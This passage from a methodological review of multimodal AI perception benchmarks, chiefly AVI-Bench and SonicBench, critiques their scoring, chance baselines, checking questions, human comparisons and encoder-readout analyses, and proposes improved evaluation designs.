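An evaluator can remove the shortcut by pairing each video with more than one soundtrack. Suppose that a cube and a sphere each bounce once, only one of the bounces makes a noise, and the question is which object made it. Two videos and two soundtracks give four items:

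| | Noise at the first bounce | Noise at the second bounce |
|---|---|---|
| Cube bounces first | Cube | Sphere |
| Sphere bounces first | Sphere | Cube |

Each video appears once with "cube" as the correct answer and once with "sphere", and so does each soundtrack. A model that uses only the video or only the sound will therefore average 50%, the same as guessing. To do better, it has to match the sound to the bounce.

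This design shows whether a model combines the two signals but not why it fails to. The separate scores for sound and vision are little help, because the joint items evidently do not make the same demands as the single-sense ones. If each joint item needed one sound judgement and one visual judgement, both as hard as the single-sense items, and the errors were independent, the joint score would be the product of the two separate scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that product is about 18% (0.2948 × 0.6267), close to its actual score of 16.5%. But it is only 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which got 26.8%, and 79% for people, who got about 91%.

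Asking three questions about every joint clip would be more informative. In the bouncing example, the questions would be which object bounced first, whether the noise came early or late, and which object made it. If a model got the first two right and the third wrong, it probably failed at combining the visual and audio information.

### Removing the sound

To check whether the joint items depend on sound, Wang and colleagues reran 27 of the models without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 16.50% to 6.70%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 26.80% to 6.70%. Most of the others also did worse, although some lost very little. Video-LLaMA2 fell less than the two Gemini models, from 21.65% to 15.46%.

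Four weaker models did slightly better without sound. Out of 388 items, PandaGPT-7B got 2 more right, Video-SALMONN 4 more and X-Instruct-BLIP 6 more. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. R1-Omni got 16 more right, but it had got none right with the sound on. These models evidently did not benefit from the soundtrack, so their joint scores don't measure how well they combine sound and picture.

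The same check on the rest of AVI-Bench supports the complaint about visual shortcuts. On 469 questions about ordinary clips, many of them musical performances, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.93% with sound and 71.38% without it. When it had to track an object matching a description in a video with sound, it scored 35.08% with the sound and 40.57% without it. The low-semantic joint items seem to depend on sound far more than these tasks do.

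However, the size of the drop is hard to interpret because every model scored well below the chance level of 24.63% once the sound was removed. A model that guessed without the sound would have scored close to that level. The models may have refused to answer, or chosen "not sure" where they could, which would be a sensible response to a question about a missing sound.

The checking question may be another cause. Wang and colleagues give "Can you hear any sound?" as one example, and they scored this experiment by the same rule as the main results. If the joint items use that question, a model that truthfully answers "no" for a silent clip fails the item even if it answers the main question correctly. Some of the drop from 16.50% to 6.70% would then come from the scoring rule and would not show whether the main question needs sound.

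Swapping soundtracks between items would avoid this problem. The model would still receive sound, so it could pass the checking question, but the sound would point to a different answer. If the model's choice of object changed with the soundtrack, the sound must have influenced it. The evaluator should also test the model with the sound but no picture. Wang and colleagues did not do this for the joint items, so their check can show that the picture alone is not enough to answer, but not that the sound alone is insufficient.

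### GPT-4o as two separate models

GPT-4o scored 0.40% on the sound items, getting 2 out of 502 right. Guessing would have got at least 125 right. At the time, OpenAI did not offer outside developers a version of GPT-4o that accepted sound and pictures together, so Wang and colleagues used two models in sequence. An audio version of GPT-4o described the sound in words, and the standard version, which accepts text and pictures, used the description to answer.

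The score therefore depends on what the description preserved as well as on what the audio model detected. Suppose an item plays a quiet tone followed by a loud one, and the audio model describes it as "two short electronic beeps". That description would be just as accurate if the loud tone came first, so the second model can't tell from it which order is correct. The second model may also answer that it can't hear anything, because it has received only text.

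GPT-4o's results on naming sounds support this explanation. In another part of AVI-Bench, models have to list the kinds of sound in a clip and count the sources of each. The GPT-4o cascade scored 24.18% there, close to the 24.91% of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the sound directly. On the PriSe sound items, the cascade scored 0.40% and Gemini scored 21.51%. A description usually names the sources of a sound but seldom records its exact pitch or level, so the cascade did much worse on questions about attributes. When Sun and colleagues gave sound directly to an audio version of GPT-4o in SonicBench, it scored well above chance on pitch.

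The joint items have a further problem, because the second model would need to know when each sound occurred to match it with the video. GPT-4o's joint score may also be a misprint. Wang and colleagues list it as 9.75% with the checking question and 4.12% without it, but an extra requirement can't increase the number of correct answers.

The cascade also affected GPT-4o's place in the overall ranking. To rank the models, Wang and colleagues first reduce the PriSe average when sound and vision are out of balance:

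U = S × (1 − |A − V| / (A + V))

Here A is the score on the sound items, V the score on the visual items, and S the average of the sound, visual and joint scores. They then combine U with F, an adjusted score for the rest of the benchmark, using the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two values:

D = 2FU / (F + U)

For GPT-4o, A is 0.40 and V is 40.27, so the part in brackets is only 0.02, and the average falls from 16.81 to 0.33. With F at 41.93, D is about 0.66. Wang and colleagues report 0.55, which the formula gives if the joint score is about 1.5% instead of 9.75%.

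GPT-4o ranked fourth of the 28 models on the basic score for the rest of the benchmark but 23rd on D. If it had matched Gemini 2.0 Flash on the sound items, its D would have been about 22 to 24, depending on which joint score is right, and it would have ranked between seventh and ninth. So most of its drop comes from its sound score, which the cascade probably lowered. Evaluators who have to use a cascade should also give the question to the audio model, so that its description covers the property the question asks about. They should also rank cascaded systems separately.

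### How current the results are

Wang and colleagues presented the benchmark in 2026 but tested much older models. The standard GPT-4o dates from August 2024, its audio version from December 2024, and the newest closed model, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from May 2025. On the project page, they call AVI-Bench "an unsolved frontier", but their results can support that only for models of this age.

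Nobody appears to have published PriSe scores for newer models. Comparisons of later omni-modal models tend to use other tests. For example, a chart from Qwen's developers, reproduced in The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video*, gives Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus 84.6 on DailyOmni and 62.8 on WorldSense, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 82.7 and 65.5. Both tests use real-world videos, so the scores don't measure how well either model judges the area of a square or the order of two sounds.

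New results should be fairly easy to obtain, since the code is public and evaluators can request the data. Wang and colleagues restrict access to the items and forbid training on them, which makes the items less likely to end up in training data. But models trained after the release may still have seen them. An evaluator who tests such a model should also make some new items of the same kind and compare the model's scores on the two sets.

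## Asking the questions, scoring the answers and testing people

The evaluator has to decide how a model should answer and which answers count as correct. These decisions can change a score as much as the stimuli do. In *PitchBench*, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better when it chose a note from a list than when it had to name the note itself.

### Open answers, options and "not sure"

An open question such as "How many tones do you hear?" is hard to get right by guessing. But it also tests whether the model can put its answer into words, and somebody has to decide whether "six or seven" counts. Multiple choice is easier to score and lets a model use partial information, but it credits some guesses. Wang and colleagues used it for all the low-semantic items in AVI-Bench and recommend more flexible formats in future, since they could not rule out guessing. If the property has a numerical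 value, asking for the number is a good compromise. A program can score the answer, and the size of the error is also useful, since answering five when there are six tones is better than answering two.

The stimulus should determine the number of answer options. If the task is to pick the louder of two sounds, there are two natural options. Playing four sounds gives four options, but then the model also has to keep track of all four. Adding implausible options doesn't help. If a picture shows seven circles and the options are 1, 7, 50 and 400, a very rough sense of quantity is enough to find the answer.

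Adding "not sure" lets a model admit that it can't tell, but ordinary scoring punishes it for doing so. Suppose that two models can each hear the difference in 60 of 100 two-option items. One guesses on the other 40 and ends up with about 80 right. The other chooses "not sure" and gets 60. To remove the advantage of guessing, the evaluator can subtract something for wrong answers:

score = R − W / (k − 1)

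R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones, and k the number of options apart from "not sure". The guessing model scores 80 − 20 = 60, the same as the cautious one. The instructions should state the penalty, because the best strategy depends on it.

### Wording

Some questions can reasonably be read in a way that makes the official answer wrong. In a sample pitch question from SonicBench, Sun and colleagues tell the model that pitch is "high if above 65", without giving a unit. The 65 is presumably a note number on the scale that digital keyboards use, where it means the F above middle C, about 349 hertz. A model that reads it as 65 hertz will call more than two octaves of notes "high" when the official answer is "low".

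The duration questions have a similar problem. All the single clips in SonicBench last 4 seconds because the experimenters padded shorter sounds with silence. One version of the question asks whether "the sound" is longer than 2.4 seconds, which is clear enough. Another asks whether the "audio clip" exceeds 2.4 seconds, and every clip does. A model that takes this version literally will always answer yes and get about half the items right, as if it could not judge duration.

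Trying the questions on a few people first would catch many such problems. The evaluator can then write several versions that people understand in the same way and report how much the score varies between them. The evaluator can also ask "Which is louder?" for half of the pairs and "Which is quieter?" for the other half. A model that always picks the louder sound will score 100% on the first half and 0% on the second. Its overall score is 50%, but the split shows that it can detect the difference in loudness and that its answer doesn't depend on which question is asked.

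Wang and colleagues gave every model the same prompts and fixed the random seed, the number that determines the random choices a model makes while generating text. When they reran two of their own baseline systems with another seed, no summary score changed by more than 2 points. This suggests that scores vary little from run to run, but the reruns didn't test the effect of prompt wording, which changed results considerably in the contrast study by Hernández-Cámara and colleagues.

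### Option order and favourite answers

Some models favour one answer whatever the question. Sun and colleagues found that MiMo-Audio favoured option A on the counting items, and its score of 50% looked the same as guessing.

Their results suggest that SALMONN, an open model from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, did something similar on a larger scale. It scored exactly 50% on 11 of the 12 recognition tasks, each of which has 100 items. A model guessing at random would get exactly 50 right on a given task only about 8% of the time, so it would be very unlikely to do so on 11 tasks. SALMONN almost certainly kept giving the same answer, which was correct for half of the items.

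On the twelfth task, distance, SALMONN and at least two other systems all scored 44%, so the correct answers are probably split 44 to 56. A model that always gave the more common answer would then score 56% without using the audio. Evaluators should balance the correct answers exactly, or report the score a model would get by always giving the most common one.

A stricter remedy is to ask every two-option question twice, swapping the options the second time, and give credit only if both answers are right. A model that always chooses A then scores 0%, and one that guesses independently each time scores 25% on average. In comparison tasks, the evaluator should also swap the order of the sounds, since a model may favour the sound played second rather than the letter B.

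A preference can also hide real ability. Suppose that a model answers "loud" to 95% of loud clips and 85% of soft ones. Its accuracy is 55% (the average of 95% and 15%), which looks close to guessing. Psychologists separate sensitivity from preference with the measure

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of loud clips that the model calls loud, F is the share of soft clips that it calls loud, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For this model, d′ is about 0.61. Under the usual assumptions, a model with the same sensitivity and no preference would get 62% right.

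### Refusals and unreadable answers

Sun and colleagues told the models to answer only "A" or "B". If their program found neither letter in the output, they recorded an abstention and counted it as an error. They also report how often each model abstained, which readers need to interpret the scores. BAT, a model designed to locate sounds, scored 0% on direction. Random guessing would have got about half of those items right, so an inability to locate sounds can't explain the score. BAT evidently failed to give answers in the required form.

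Counting abstentions as errors is fair if the evaluator wants to know how useful the complete system is, but it is a poor measure of hearing. Suppose a model gives readable answers to 60 of 200 two-option items and gets 45 of them right. It scores 22.5% on all items and 75% on those it answered. If it had guessed on the other 140, it would have scored about 57.5%. An evaluator should publish the numbers of right, wrong and missing answers so that readers can work out all three figures. The 75% could overstate how well the model hears, because it may have answered only the easy items.

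The program that extracts the answers can make mistakes. Sun and colleagues used a series of search rules, the last of which accepts any standalone "a" or "b" in either case. The article "a" fits this rule, so the program would record "I hear a piano" as a choice of option A. A model that described the sounds instead of following the instructions could then score about 50% and appear to favour A. The evaluator can avoid this by accepting only capital letters and reading a sample of the longer answers by hand.

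Wang and colleagues instead had another language model, GLM-4-Flash, rewrite the answers in a standard form. This handles varied phrasing better, but the rewriting model may turn a vague answer into a definite one. It should not see the correct answer, and it needs a way to report that the tested model gave no answer. The leniency of the scoring can change results a great deal. In the study by Jin and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro's two scores differed by almost 19 points.

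### Correcting for guessing

The correction for guessing, (score − chance) / (100 − chance) × 100, puts formats with different chance levels on the same scale. Qwen3-Omni's 72% on the two-option items of SonicBench becomes (72 − 50) / 50 × 100 = 44%. With four options, the same 72% would become (72 − 25) / 75 × 100, or about 63%. The human score of 91% becomes 82%, so the gap between people and the best model doubles from 19 points to 38.

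Offering more options can also make the corrected score more precise. Suppose a model can answer 20% of the items and picks at random on the rest. It will score about 60% with two options and 40% with four. With 200 items, both raw scores have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The correction raises that error to 6.9 points for two options but only 4.6 for four. The two-option test would need 2.25 times as many items to be equally precise.

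All this assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among all the options. In one ordinary AVI-Bench task, a model has to say whether a sound matches a video, answering yes, no or not sure. Wang and colleagues set chance at 33.33%. But if "not sure" is never correct, a model that guesses between yes and no will get about 50%. Four quite different models scored exactly 52.40%, which suggests that they gave the same answer almost every time. Each still scores about 29% after the correction.

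Wang and colleagues also replace negative corrected scores with zero. This hides scores far below chance, which are often the clearest sign of a format fault. It also raises the average score of models that guess, because their below-chance results no longer offset their above-chance ones. On tasks with 100 two-option items, a model that always guessed would average about 4% instead of zero.

The final AVI-Bench ranking makes little use of the correction for guessing. Corrected scores only help set a penalty for models that do better at reasoning than at perception or understanding. The penalty reduces an uncorrected score, and the scores for the low-semantic items are also uncorrected, so the ranking still gives models some credit for guessing.

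### Double confirmation

Wang and colleagues added the checking questions in AVI-Bench to exclude guesses and invented answers, and they call the method double confirmation. Each check, such as "Can you see any object?", has its own wrong options. The table shows percentage scores with and without the rule that a model must answer both questions correctly:

| Model | Sound, no check | Sound, with check | Visual, no check | Visual, with check | Joint, no check | Joint, with check |
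|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.44 | 29.48 | 63.83 | 62.67 | 18.56 | 16.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.26 | 23.11 | 64.84 | 44.04 | 24.74 | 24.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31.47 | 21.51 | 59.80 | 40.13 | 26.80 | 26.80 |
| Human-Omni 7B | 28.29 | 15.54 | 40.08 | 19.47 | 40.72 | 15.46 |
| Human-Omni 0.5B | 31.47 | 0.00 | 20.57 | 4.56 | 21.13 | 14.43 |
| GPT-4o | 2.79 | 0.40 | 60.27 | 40.27 | 4.12 | 9.75 |

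The rule changes which models score highest. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the visual items, and Human-Omni 7B, an open model that does poorly elsewhere, has the best joint score.

Without the check, Human-Omni 0.5B scored 31.47% on sound, close to the published chance level of 29.66%. With the check, it scored zero. Wang and colleagues found it suspicious that such a small model had matched Gemini 2.0 Flash and slightly outscored its own 7-billion-parameter version, but a score so close to chance needs little explanation. Correcting for guessing would have lowered it to about 3%.

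Human-Omni 0.5B passed none of the checking questions, which shows that something went wrong with them. It would have passed some by guessing, so it must have given the same wrong answer every time, or answers that the scoring program could not use. Neither would show that it can't detect sound.

The rule can also deny credit to a model that does perceive the stimulus. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 64.84% of the visual questions right, against a published chance level of 26.70%. Correcting for guessing gives 52%, but the model scored only 44.04% under double confirmation. It therefore probably failed checks on some items that it had perceived correctly. If those items showed a plain texture or a patch of colour, "no" would be a defensible answer to "Can you see any object?"

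### What the check does to chance

A model that guesses has a 25% chance of getting a four-option question right, but only an 8.3% chance (1/4 × 1/3) of getting both the question and a three-option check right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 29.48% on sound includes a check, so the published chance level of 29.66% is too high a baseline for it and makes the model look as if it was guessing. If the check has at least three options, guessing at both would give less than 10%. Without the check, the model scored 39.44%, which is also well above 29.66%.

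The number of joint questions probably needs a larger revision, from the 388 that Wang and colleagues list to 194. Every joint score except GPT-4o's 9.75% corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 194. The option counts fit this too, since 160 items have six options and 34 have eight, which makes 194, and the other 194 have three. The three-option items are probably the checks.

If so, the published chance level of 24.63% averages questions and checks together, and is the wrong baseline for either score. Guessing would get about 16% of the joint questions right ((160/6 + 34/8) / 194), or about 5% if the check must also be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 18.56% without the check is then roughly what guessing would give, rather than far below it. Gemini 2.0 Flash's 26.80% is clearly better than guessing, at 52 right answers compared with about 31. When Wang and colleagues removed the sound, both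 models dropped to 6.70%, close to the 5% expected from guessing on both the question and its check.

Human-Omni 7B did much better still without the check, at 40.72%. It may have used information from the clips, or the correct answer may often be an option it tends to choose.

GPT-4o's two joint scores can't both be right if they come from the same answers. Requiring a second correct answer can't raise a score, yet GPT-4o's rises from 4.12% to 9.75%. Wang and colleagues might have scored two separate runs, but 9.75% looks like a mistake anyway, because no whole number of correct answers out of 194 or 388 gives that percentage. Their published ranking score for GPT-4o, 0.55, fits 3 correct answers out of 194, or 1.55%, which is below 4.12%, as it should be under the stricter rule. An evaluator who gets the items from Wang and colleagues could settle the question by rerunning the model and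 keeping both sets of answers.

A better check would test the same property as the main question. The evaluator could swap the two tones and ask again which is louder, instead of asking whether there is any sound. The published results should include four counts for every model: both answers right, only the main answer right, only the check right, and neither right. Readers could then see whether a low score came from the main question or the check.

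### How much of a difference is luck

A test uses a limited number of items, and another set of the same kind would give a slightly different score. If the items are independent, the usual 95% margin for a proportion p measured on n items is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29.48% on 502 sound items, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points either way. But the sound scores all correspond to whole numbers out of 251, so the 502 items probably include the checks as well. With 251 questions, the margin is about 5.6 points, and the gap between Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 23.11%, may be due to chance. However, both models answered the same questions, so a direct comparison is more precise than the two margins suggest.

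SonicBench has 200 items for each attribute, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. A model that scores 57% on one attribute is hard to tell from one that is guessing. The main results include 432 scores, from 36 systems on 12 attributes. If every system had guessed on every item, about 12 of those scores would still have reached 57%. An evaluator who picks out each model's best attribute should expect some of these apparent strengths to disappear in a second test.

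When two models answer the same items, the items that only one model gets right are the useful ones for comparing them. Suppose model A gets 57% of 200 items right and model B gets 50%. If evaluators treat the results as separate samples, the 7-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points and could easily be luck. But suppose the models differ on only 30 items, with A right on 22 and B right on 8. Comparing the models item by item then gives a standard error of about 2.7 points, and luck is unlikely to explain the difference. Evaluators can make this comparison only if they keep each model's result for every item.

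The margin does not cover faults that affect all items alike. If a model misunderstands the question, adding items will narrow the margin but will not correct for the misunderstanding.

### Testing people fairly

A human score shows whether the items are as easy as the evaluator thinks. People should get the same stimuli, questions and options as the models. The software may reduce a video to one frame per second or a sound to one channel. In that case, the evaluator can test people on the original to see what they can do with the whole signal, and on the reduced version to see whether the model had enough information to answer.

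Equipment matters more for people than for models. Listeners should wear headphones, set the volume with a sample sound and keep it there. In online tests, an evaluator can check for headphones by playing three tones, one quieter than the others and another inverted in one channel, and asking which is quietest. Over loudspeakers, the inverted tone partly cancels itself in the air and sounds quiet, so people choose it by mistake. For pictures, participants need a screen large enough to show each image without shrinking it, and a short colour-vision test if the questions involve colour.

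Researchers also have to choose how often people can replay the material. Sun and colleagues played each clip to their listeners three times, and Wang and colleagues let people replay the material as often as they liked. Replaying reduces errors from lapses of attention, which makes sense when testing whether people can hear the difference at all, but it would be a mistake in a test of memory or speed.

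People also learn during a session, which models usually can't do because they get each item in a fresh conversation. After hearing ten clips, a listener has some idea of which ones count as loud in this test. Mixing the attributes and giving no feedback reduces this advantage. The evaluator can also give the model a few earlier clips as examples to see whether they help it too.

SonicBench tested three people on 240 items, ten for each combination of attribute and task, with the correct answers split evenly between A and B. Each person needed about three hours. Their individual averages work out at about 92%, 88% and 95%. Treating the three as a random sample of listeners gives an average of 91%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. That margin is wide, but the best model's score of 72% is still well below that range.

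We can learn very little about single attributes from the same data. When comparing how hard two notes were struck, the three listeners scored 90%, 60% and 100%. The average of 83% has a margin of error of about 50 points, so it is almost useless as a human standard. The listener who scored 60% did slightly worse than Qwen3-Omni, which scored 64% on the full set. Testing more people would help. Giving each person more items would also help, because with only ten items, one mistake changes a person's score by 10 points.

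Item selection may also have raised the human scores. Sun and colleagues had expert listeners check every item and discard those whose difference was not obvious. This is a sensible way to remove bad items, but nobody discarded items for being hard for models, so the remaining ones somewhat favour people.

AVI-Bench had twice as many participants, but it describes its human test as a pilot study and reports only average scores. Six people answered some of the tasks, and their averages on the low-semantic items ranged from about 86% for sound to 92% for images and video. If these people varied about as much as the SonicBench listeners, each average would have a margin of error of roughly 4 points. Even with that margin, people clearly did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the gap between the sound and visual items is too small to be confident that people find the sound items harder.

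It is also unclear whether the six people had to pass the checking questions. Wang and colleagues compare the people's scores with model scores that include the check. If people answered only the main questions, their 86.11% for sound should be compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 39.44% without the check, not its 29.48% with it. The gap would still be large, but about 10 points of the reported gap would come from the scoring rule.

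Testing 20 people who vary as much as the SonicBench listeners would give an overall average with a margin of error of less than 2 points. It would also give some idea of the range of normal performance, as long as the participants were not all young researchers with good hearing. Comparing a model's mistakes with people's requires several people to answer each item, because a single wrong answer may be due to a lapse of attention rather than a difficult item.

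## Finding where in the model the failure arises

To fix a low score, a developer needs to know which part of the model to change. The information needed for an answer can be lost before the encoder, in the encoder or in the projector. It can also reach the language backbone intact without affecting the answer. The developer can detect any loss before the encoder by saving and measuring the signal that enters it. To tell the other cases apart, the developer needs to measure how much of the information remains after each part.

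### Readouts at each stage

The kind of small classifier that serves as an encoder readout also works further along the chain. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained classifiers on the output of the encoder, the projector and the language model, and compared their accuracy with that of the model's own answers. The stage at which accuracy falls points to the fault. The table shows invented percentage scores for a two-option question about loudness:

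| Encoder output | Projector output | Backbone output | Written answer | Likely site of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 54 | 53 | 50 | Encoder or earlier |
| 92 | 56 | 55 | 50 | Projector |
| 92 | 90 | 57 | 50 | Backbone |
| 92 | 90 | 88 | 50 | Turning the result into an answer |

This reasoning relies on a rule from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, Z₁ the encoder's output, and Z₂ the projector's output, which the projector computes from Z₁ alone. Then

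I(Y; Z₂) ≤ I(Y; Z₁)

where I, the mutual information, is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The projector can't restore what the encoder has discarded. It can make information easier to extract, however, so a readout's accuracy may rise from one stage to the next. A low readout score therefore shows only that this classifier, with this much training, did not find the property.

A correct answer is stronger evidence. If a model reliably answers an item correctly and the question does not give the answer away, the information must have passed through every stage, even if the readouts performed poorly.

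### Eight audio encoders

Sun and colleagues tested the encoders of eight of the systems in SonicBench. For each attribute and each kind of task, they did the following:

1. They ran the 100 clips through the frozen encoder, which produces a list of numbers for each short stretch of time.
2. They used a trainable linear layer to turn each list into 256 numbers, and averaged these over the whole clip.
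3. They passed the average to a second linear layer with two outputs, one for each answer.
4. They trained these two layers on half of the clips for up to 20 passes, stopping early if accuracy on validation clips no longer improved.
5. They scored the classifier on the other half.

With 12 attributes and two kinds of task, this makes 24 classifiers for each encoder. The table compares their average accuracy with that of the full models, in per cent:

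| System | Single clips: readout | Single clips: full model | Comparisons: readout | Comparisons: full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 70 | 50 | 63 | 50 |
| VITA-Audio | 69 | 50 | 57 | 50 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 75 | 52 | 58 | 52 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 74 | 56 | 63 | 54 |
| MiDashengLM | 75 | 61 | 62 | 58 |
| Kimi-Audio | 74 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 74 | 68 | 56 | 62 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 75 | 74 | 53 | 71 |

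(SALMONN has two encoders, and the table shows the one with the better overall readout.)

Across both kinds of task, the readouts averaged 63–69%. Four of the full models averaged 50–55%, MiDashengLM averaged 60%, and Kimi-Audio averaged 67%, 2 points below its readout. Qwen2.5-Omni matched its readout, and Qwen3-Omni beat its own by 8 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that the encoders capture the properties and that the failure arises mainly in the later stages. They suggest that the two Qwen models are exceptions because their training protected the encoder from damage. But readouts from the Qwen encoders did no better than those from the others, so the Qwen models probably make better use of what their encoders provide.

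The test of reverberation in single clips gives the best evidence for a fault after the encoder. Each clip is either dry or clearly reverberant, and the encoder readouts scored 96–100%. Yet the answers from SALMONN, VITA-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and MiDashengLM all scored 50%, and those from Step-Audio 2 mini scored 52%. Kimi-Audio's answers scored 95%, so a model of this kind can do the task. The encoders of Kimi-Audio and Qwen2-Audio started as the same version of Whisper, and their readouts scored 100% and 98%. The 45-point gap between the models' answers must therefore arise mostly after the encoder, although Kimi-Audio also receives the sound as discrete codes.

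This still doesn't show whether the failure arises in the projector or the backbone, because Sun and colleagues took readouts only from the encoders. The projectors in Step-Audio 2 mini and Kimi-Audio could easily lose detail because they shorten the sequence of features, and so could the one in SALMONN, which condenses each window of time into a few summary vectors. Some models also scored exactly 50%, which suggests that they gave the same answer every time. This can happen even if the information reaches the backbone.

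### Weaknesses of the comparison

Each classifier had only 50 test clips. A classifier that guessed would get at least 30 right about 10% of the time, so two or three of the 24 classifiers for each encoder should reach 60% by luck. Sun and colleagues mention only a training half and an evaluation half. If they also used the evaluation half to decide when to stop training, the scores are probably a few points too high. The overall averages are much more reliable because each covers 1,200 clips and has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Luck can't explain an average of 63%, and a few points of inflation probably can't either.

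The classifiers also had labelled examples, which the models did not. A classifier can learn roughly where the line between "high" and "low" pitch falls from fifty training clips, whereas the model had only the question, which might give the boundary as "65" without a unit. For duration, most readouts of single clips scored 90–100%, while the full models scored 50–80%. A classifier that averages over the clip can learn to measure how much of it is silent padding, without interpreting the phrase "the audio clip". Giving the model the same labelled clips in its prompt would make the comparison fairer. Training identical classifiers on the later stages would be better still, because every stage would then be tested with the same labelled examples.

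Other features of the method put the readouts at a disadvantage. Step-Audio 2 mini correctly classified 98% of single background sounds such as rain and fire, but the readouts from its encoder scored close to chance on both timbre and texture (52% and 56%). These two labels appear to have been mixed up, but that doesn't matter here because both scores are near chance. The model receives sound through its encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained the information. The readouts may have failed because they never received the question. If one item offers "rain or fire" and another offers "crowd or rain", the letter of the correct answer depends on the options, and no classifier can predict it from the sound alone.

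Averaging over time causes a similar problem in the comparison tasks. Suppose that an encoder's features simply recorded the loudness at each moment. A quiet clip followed by a loud one would have the same average as the loud clip followed by the quiet one, so a classifier couldn't tell which came first. Real encoders usually include some information about position, which may be why the readouts did slightly better than chance. Sun and colleagues take the low comparison scores as a sign that encoders lack a way to compare parts of a recording. But Qwen3-Omni got 92% of its brightness comparisons right while its readout scored 52%. A fairer classifier would average the two clips separately and base its answer on

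w · (z̄₂ − z̄₁)

where z̄₁ and z̄₂ are the average features of the two clips and w is a list of learned weights.

This weakness also explains most of the apparent exceptions. Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni did not outperform their readouts on single clips. They did so only on comparisons, where averaging weakened the classifier.

Even if a classifier can predict loudness perfectly from the encoder's output, the rest of the model may not be able to use that information. Loudness might affect only a small part of the output, in a combination of numbers that the classifier is trained to detect but the projector was never trained to pass on. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher can shift the encoder's output in the direction that corresponds to "louder" in the classifier and check whether the model's answer changes. If the answer stays the same while the classifier's prediction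 clearly changes, the model is probably not using the information.

### Front and back from a single channel

The readouts for direction need a separate check. They scored 68–76% on single clips, even though several of the encoders are versions of Whisper, which receives only one channel. The SonicBench task is to tell front from back, and one channel can preserve a cue for that, the ears' effect on the balance of frequencies. These scores would be very surprising if the task were to tell left from right.

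The clips contain that cue only if they come from a recording with artificial ears or from software that imitates them. Sun and colleagues took the direction clips from LOCATA, a collection recorded with four microphone arrays, and a plain microphone array has no outer ears. Their software can add the effect of a head and ears, but they don't say whether they added it to these clips.

The classifiers may instead have used accidental differences between the recordings. If the talkers in front stood closer to the microphones, for example, their voices would be louder and have less echo. Clips from the same recording could also have ended up in both halves of the data, and a classifier could then learn to recognise the recording. An evaluator can prevent this by keeping all the clips from one recording in the same half. Training a classifier on only the average spectrum of the single channel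 would also help. If it did as well as the encoder readouts, the balance of frequencies would be enough to explain their scores.

The full models scored only 43–50% on these clips. If the classifiers relied on ear filtering, the models failed to use a real cue to direction. But if the classifiers relied on recording artifacts, the gap is not evidence of a fault in the models, because models shouldn't use those artifacts to judge direction.

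### Swapping parts in AVI-Bench

Replacing one part of a system and testing the system again can help locate a failure without a trained classifier. Wang and colleagues tried this on a system that scored 8.58 on their combined measure of ordinary and low-semantic tasks. A newer audio encoder raised the score to 13.74, and a newer language backbone raised it to 13.66. Each change increased the score by about 60%, so both parts evidently limited the original system.

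The combined score doesn't show that the first result comes from better hearing or the second from better reasoning. A newer encoder may help the model name everyday sounds without registering pitch or loudness any more accurately. A newer backbone may follow instructions better and so pass more of the checking questions. Replacing either part also usually means retraining the projector that connects the two.

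The combined score also exaggerates some small changes because it penalises a system whose sound and visual scores are far apart. Suppose a system scores 5% on the low-semantic sound items, 25% on the visual items and 10% on the joint items, with an adjusted score of 30 on the ordinary tasks. Its combined score is 7.7. If only the sound score rises, to 10%, the combined score rises to 13.3. A gain like those in the experiment could therefore come from about 13 more correct answers out of 251 sound questions.

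An evaluator would need the separate scores for low-semantic sounds, with and without the checking question, after each swap to learn about perception. Testing a system with both new parts would also help. If the two gains were independent, its combined score should be about 18.8 (8.58 + 5.16 + 5.08). A much lower score would suggest that the new parts mostly fix the same errors, and a much higher score would suggest that each part depends on the other.

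### Colour and shape in image encoders

An image encoder can lose information about a picture's layout because its training rewards something else. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether encoders register the overall arrangement of a picture. They made two scrambled copies of each picture that kept its local texture but not its layout. The correct odd one out was the original, and an encoder's choice was the image whose features were least like those of the other two. Encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, or to match pictures with captions, did better than encoders trained to classify objects, and some beat the human average. Further training in classification made encoders considerably worse at the task.

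Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, compared about 50 encoders with human colour vision. People can't distinguish a colour from its closest neighbours, and on a colour chart these neighbours form an ellipse, because people are more sensitive to some changes of colour than to others. For each of 18 reference colours, the experimenters sampled 500 nearby colours, 250 inside the ellipse and 250 outside. They gave the encoder each colour as a plain patch and selected the 250 whose features were closest to those of the reference. Their score is the overlap between the selected set P and the set G inside the ellipse:

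IoU = |G ∩ P| / |G ∪ P|

A score of 1 means the two sets are identical. The best encoder, AIM-v2, scored about 0.22. Ehab and colleagues conclude that current training does not naturally produce human-like colour thresholds.

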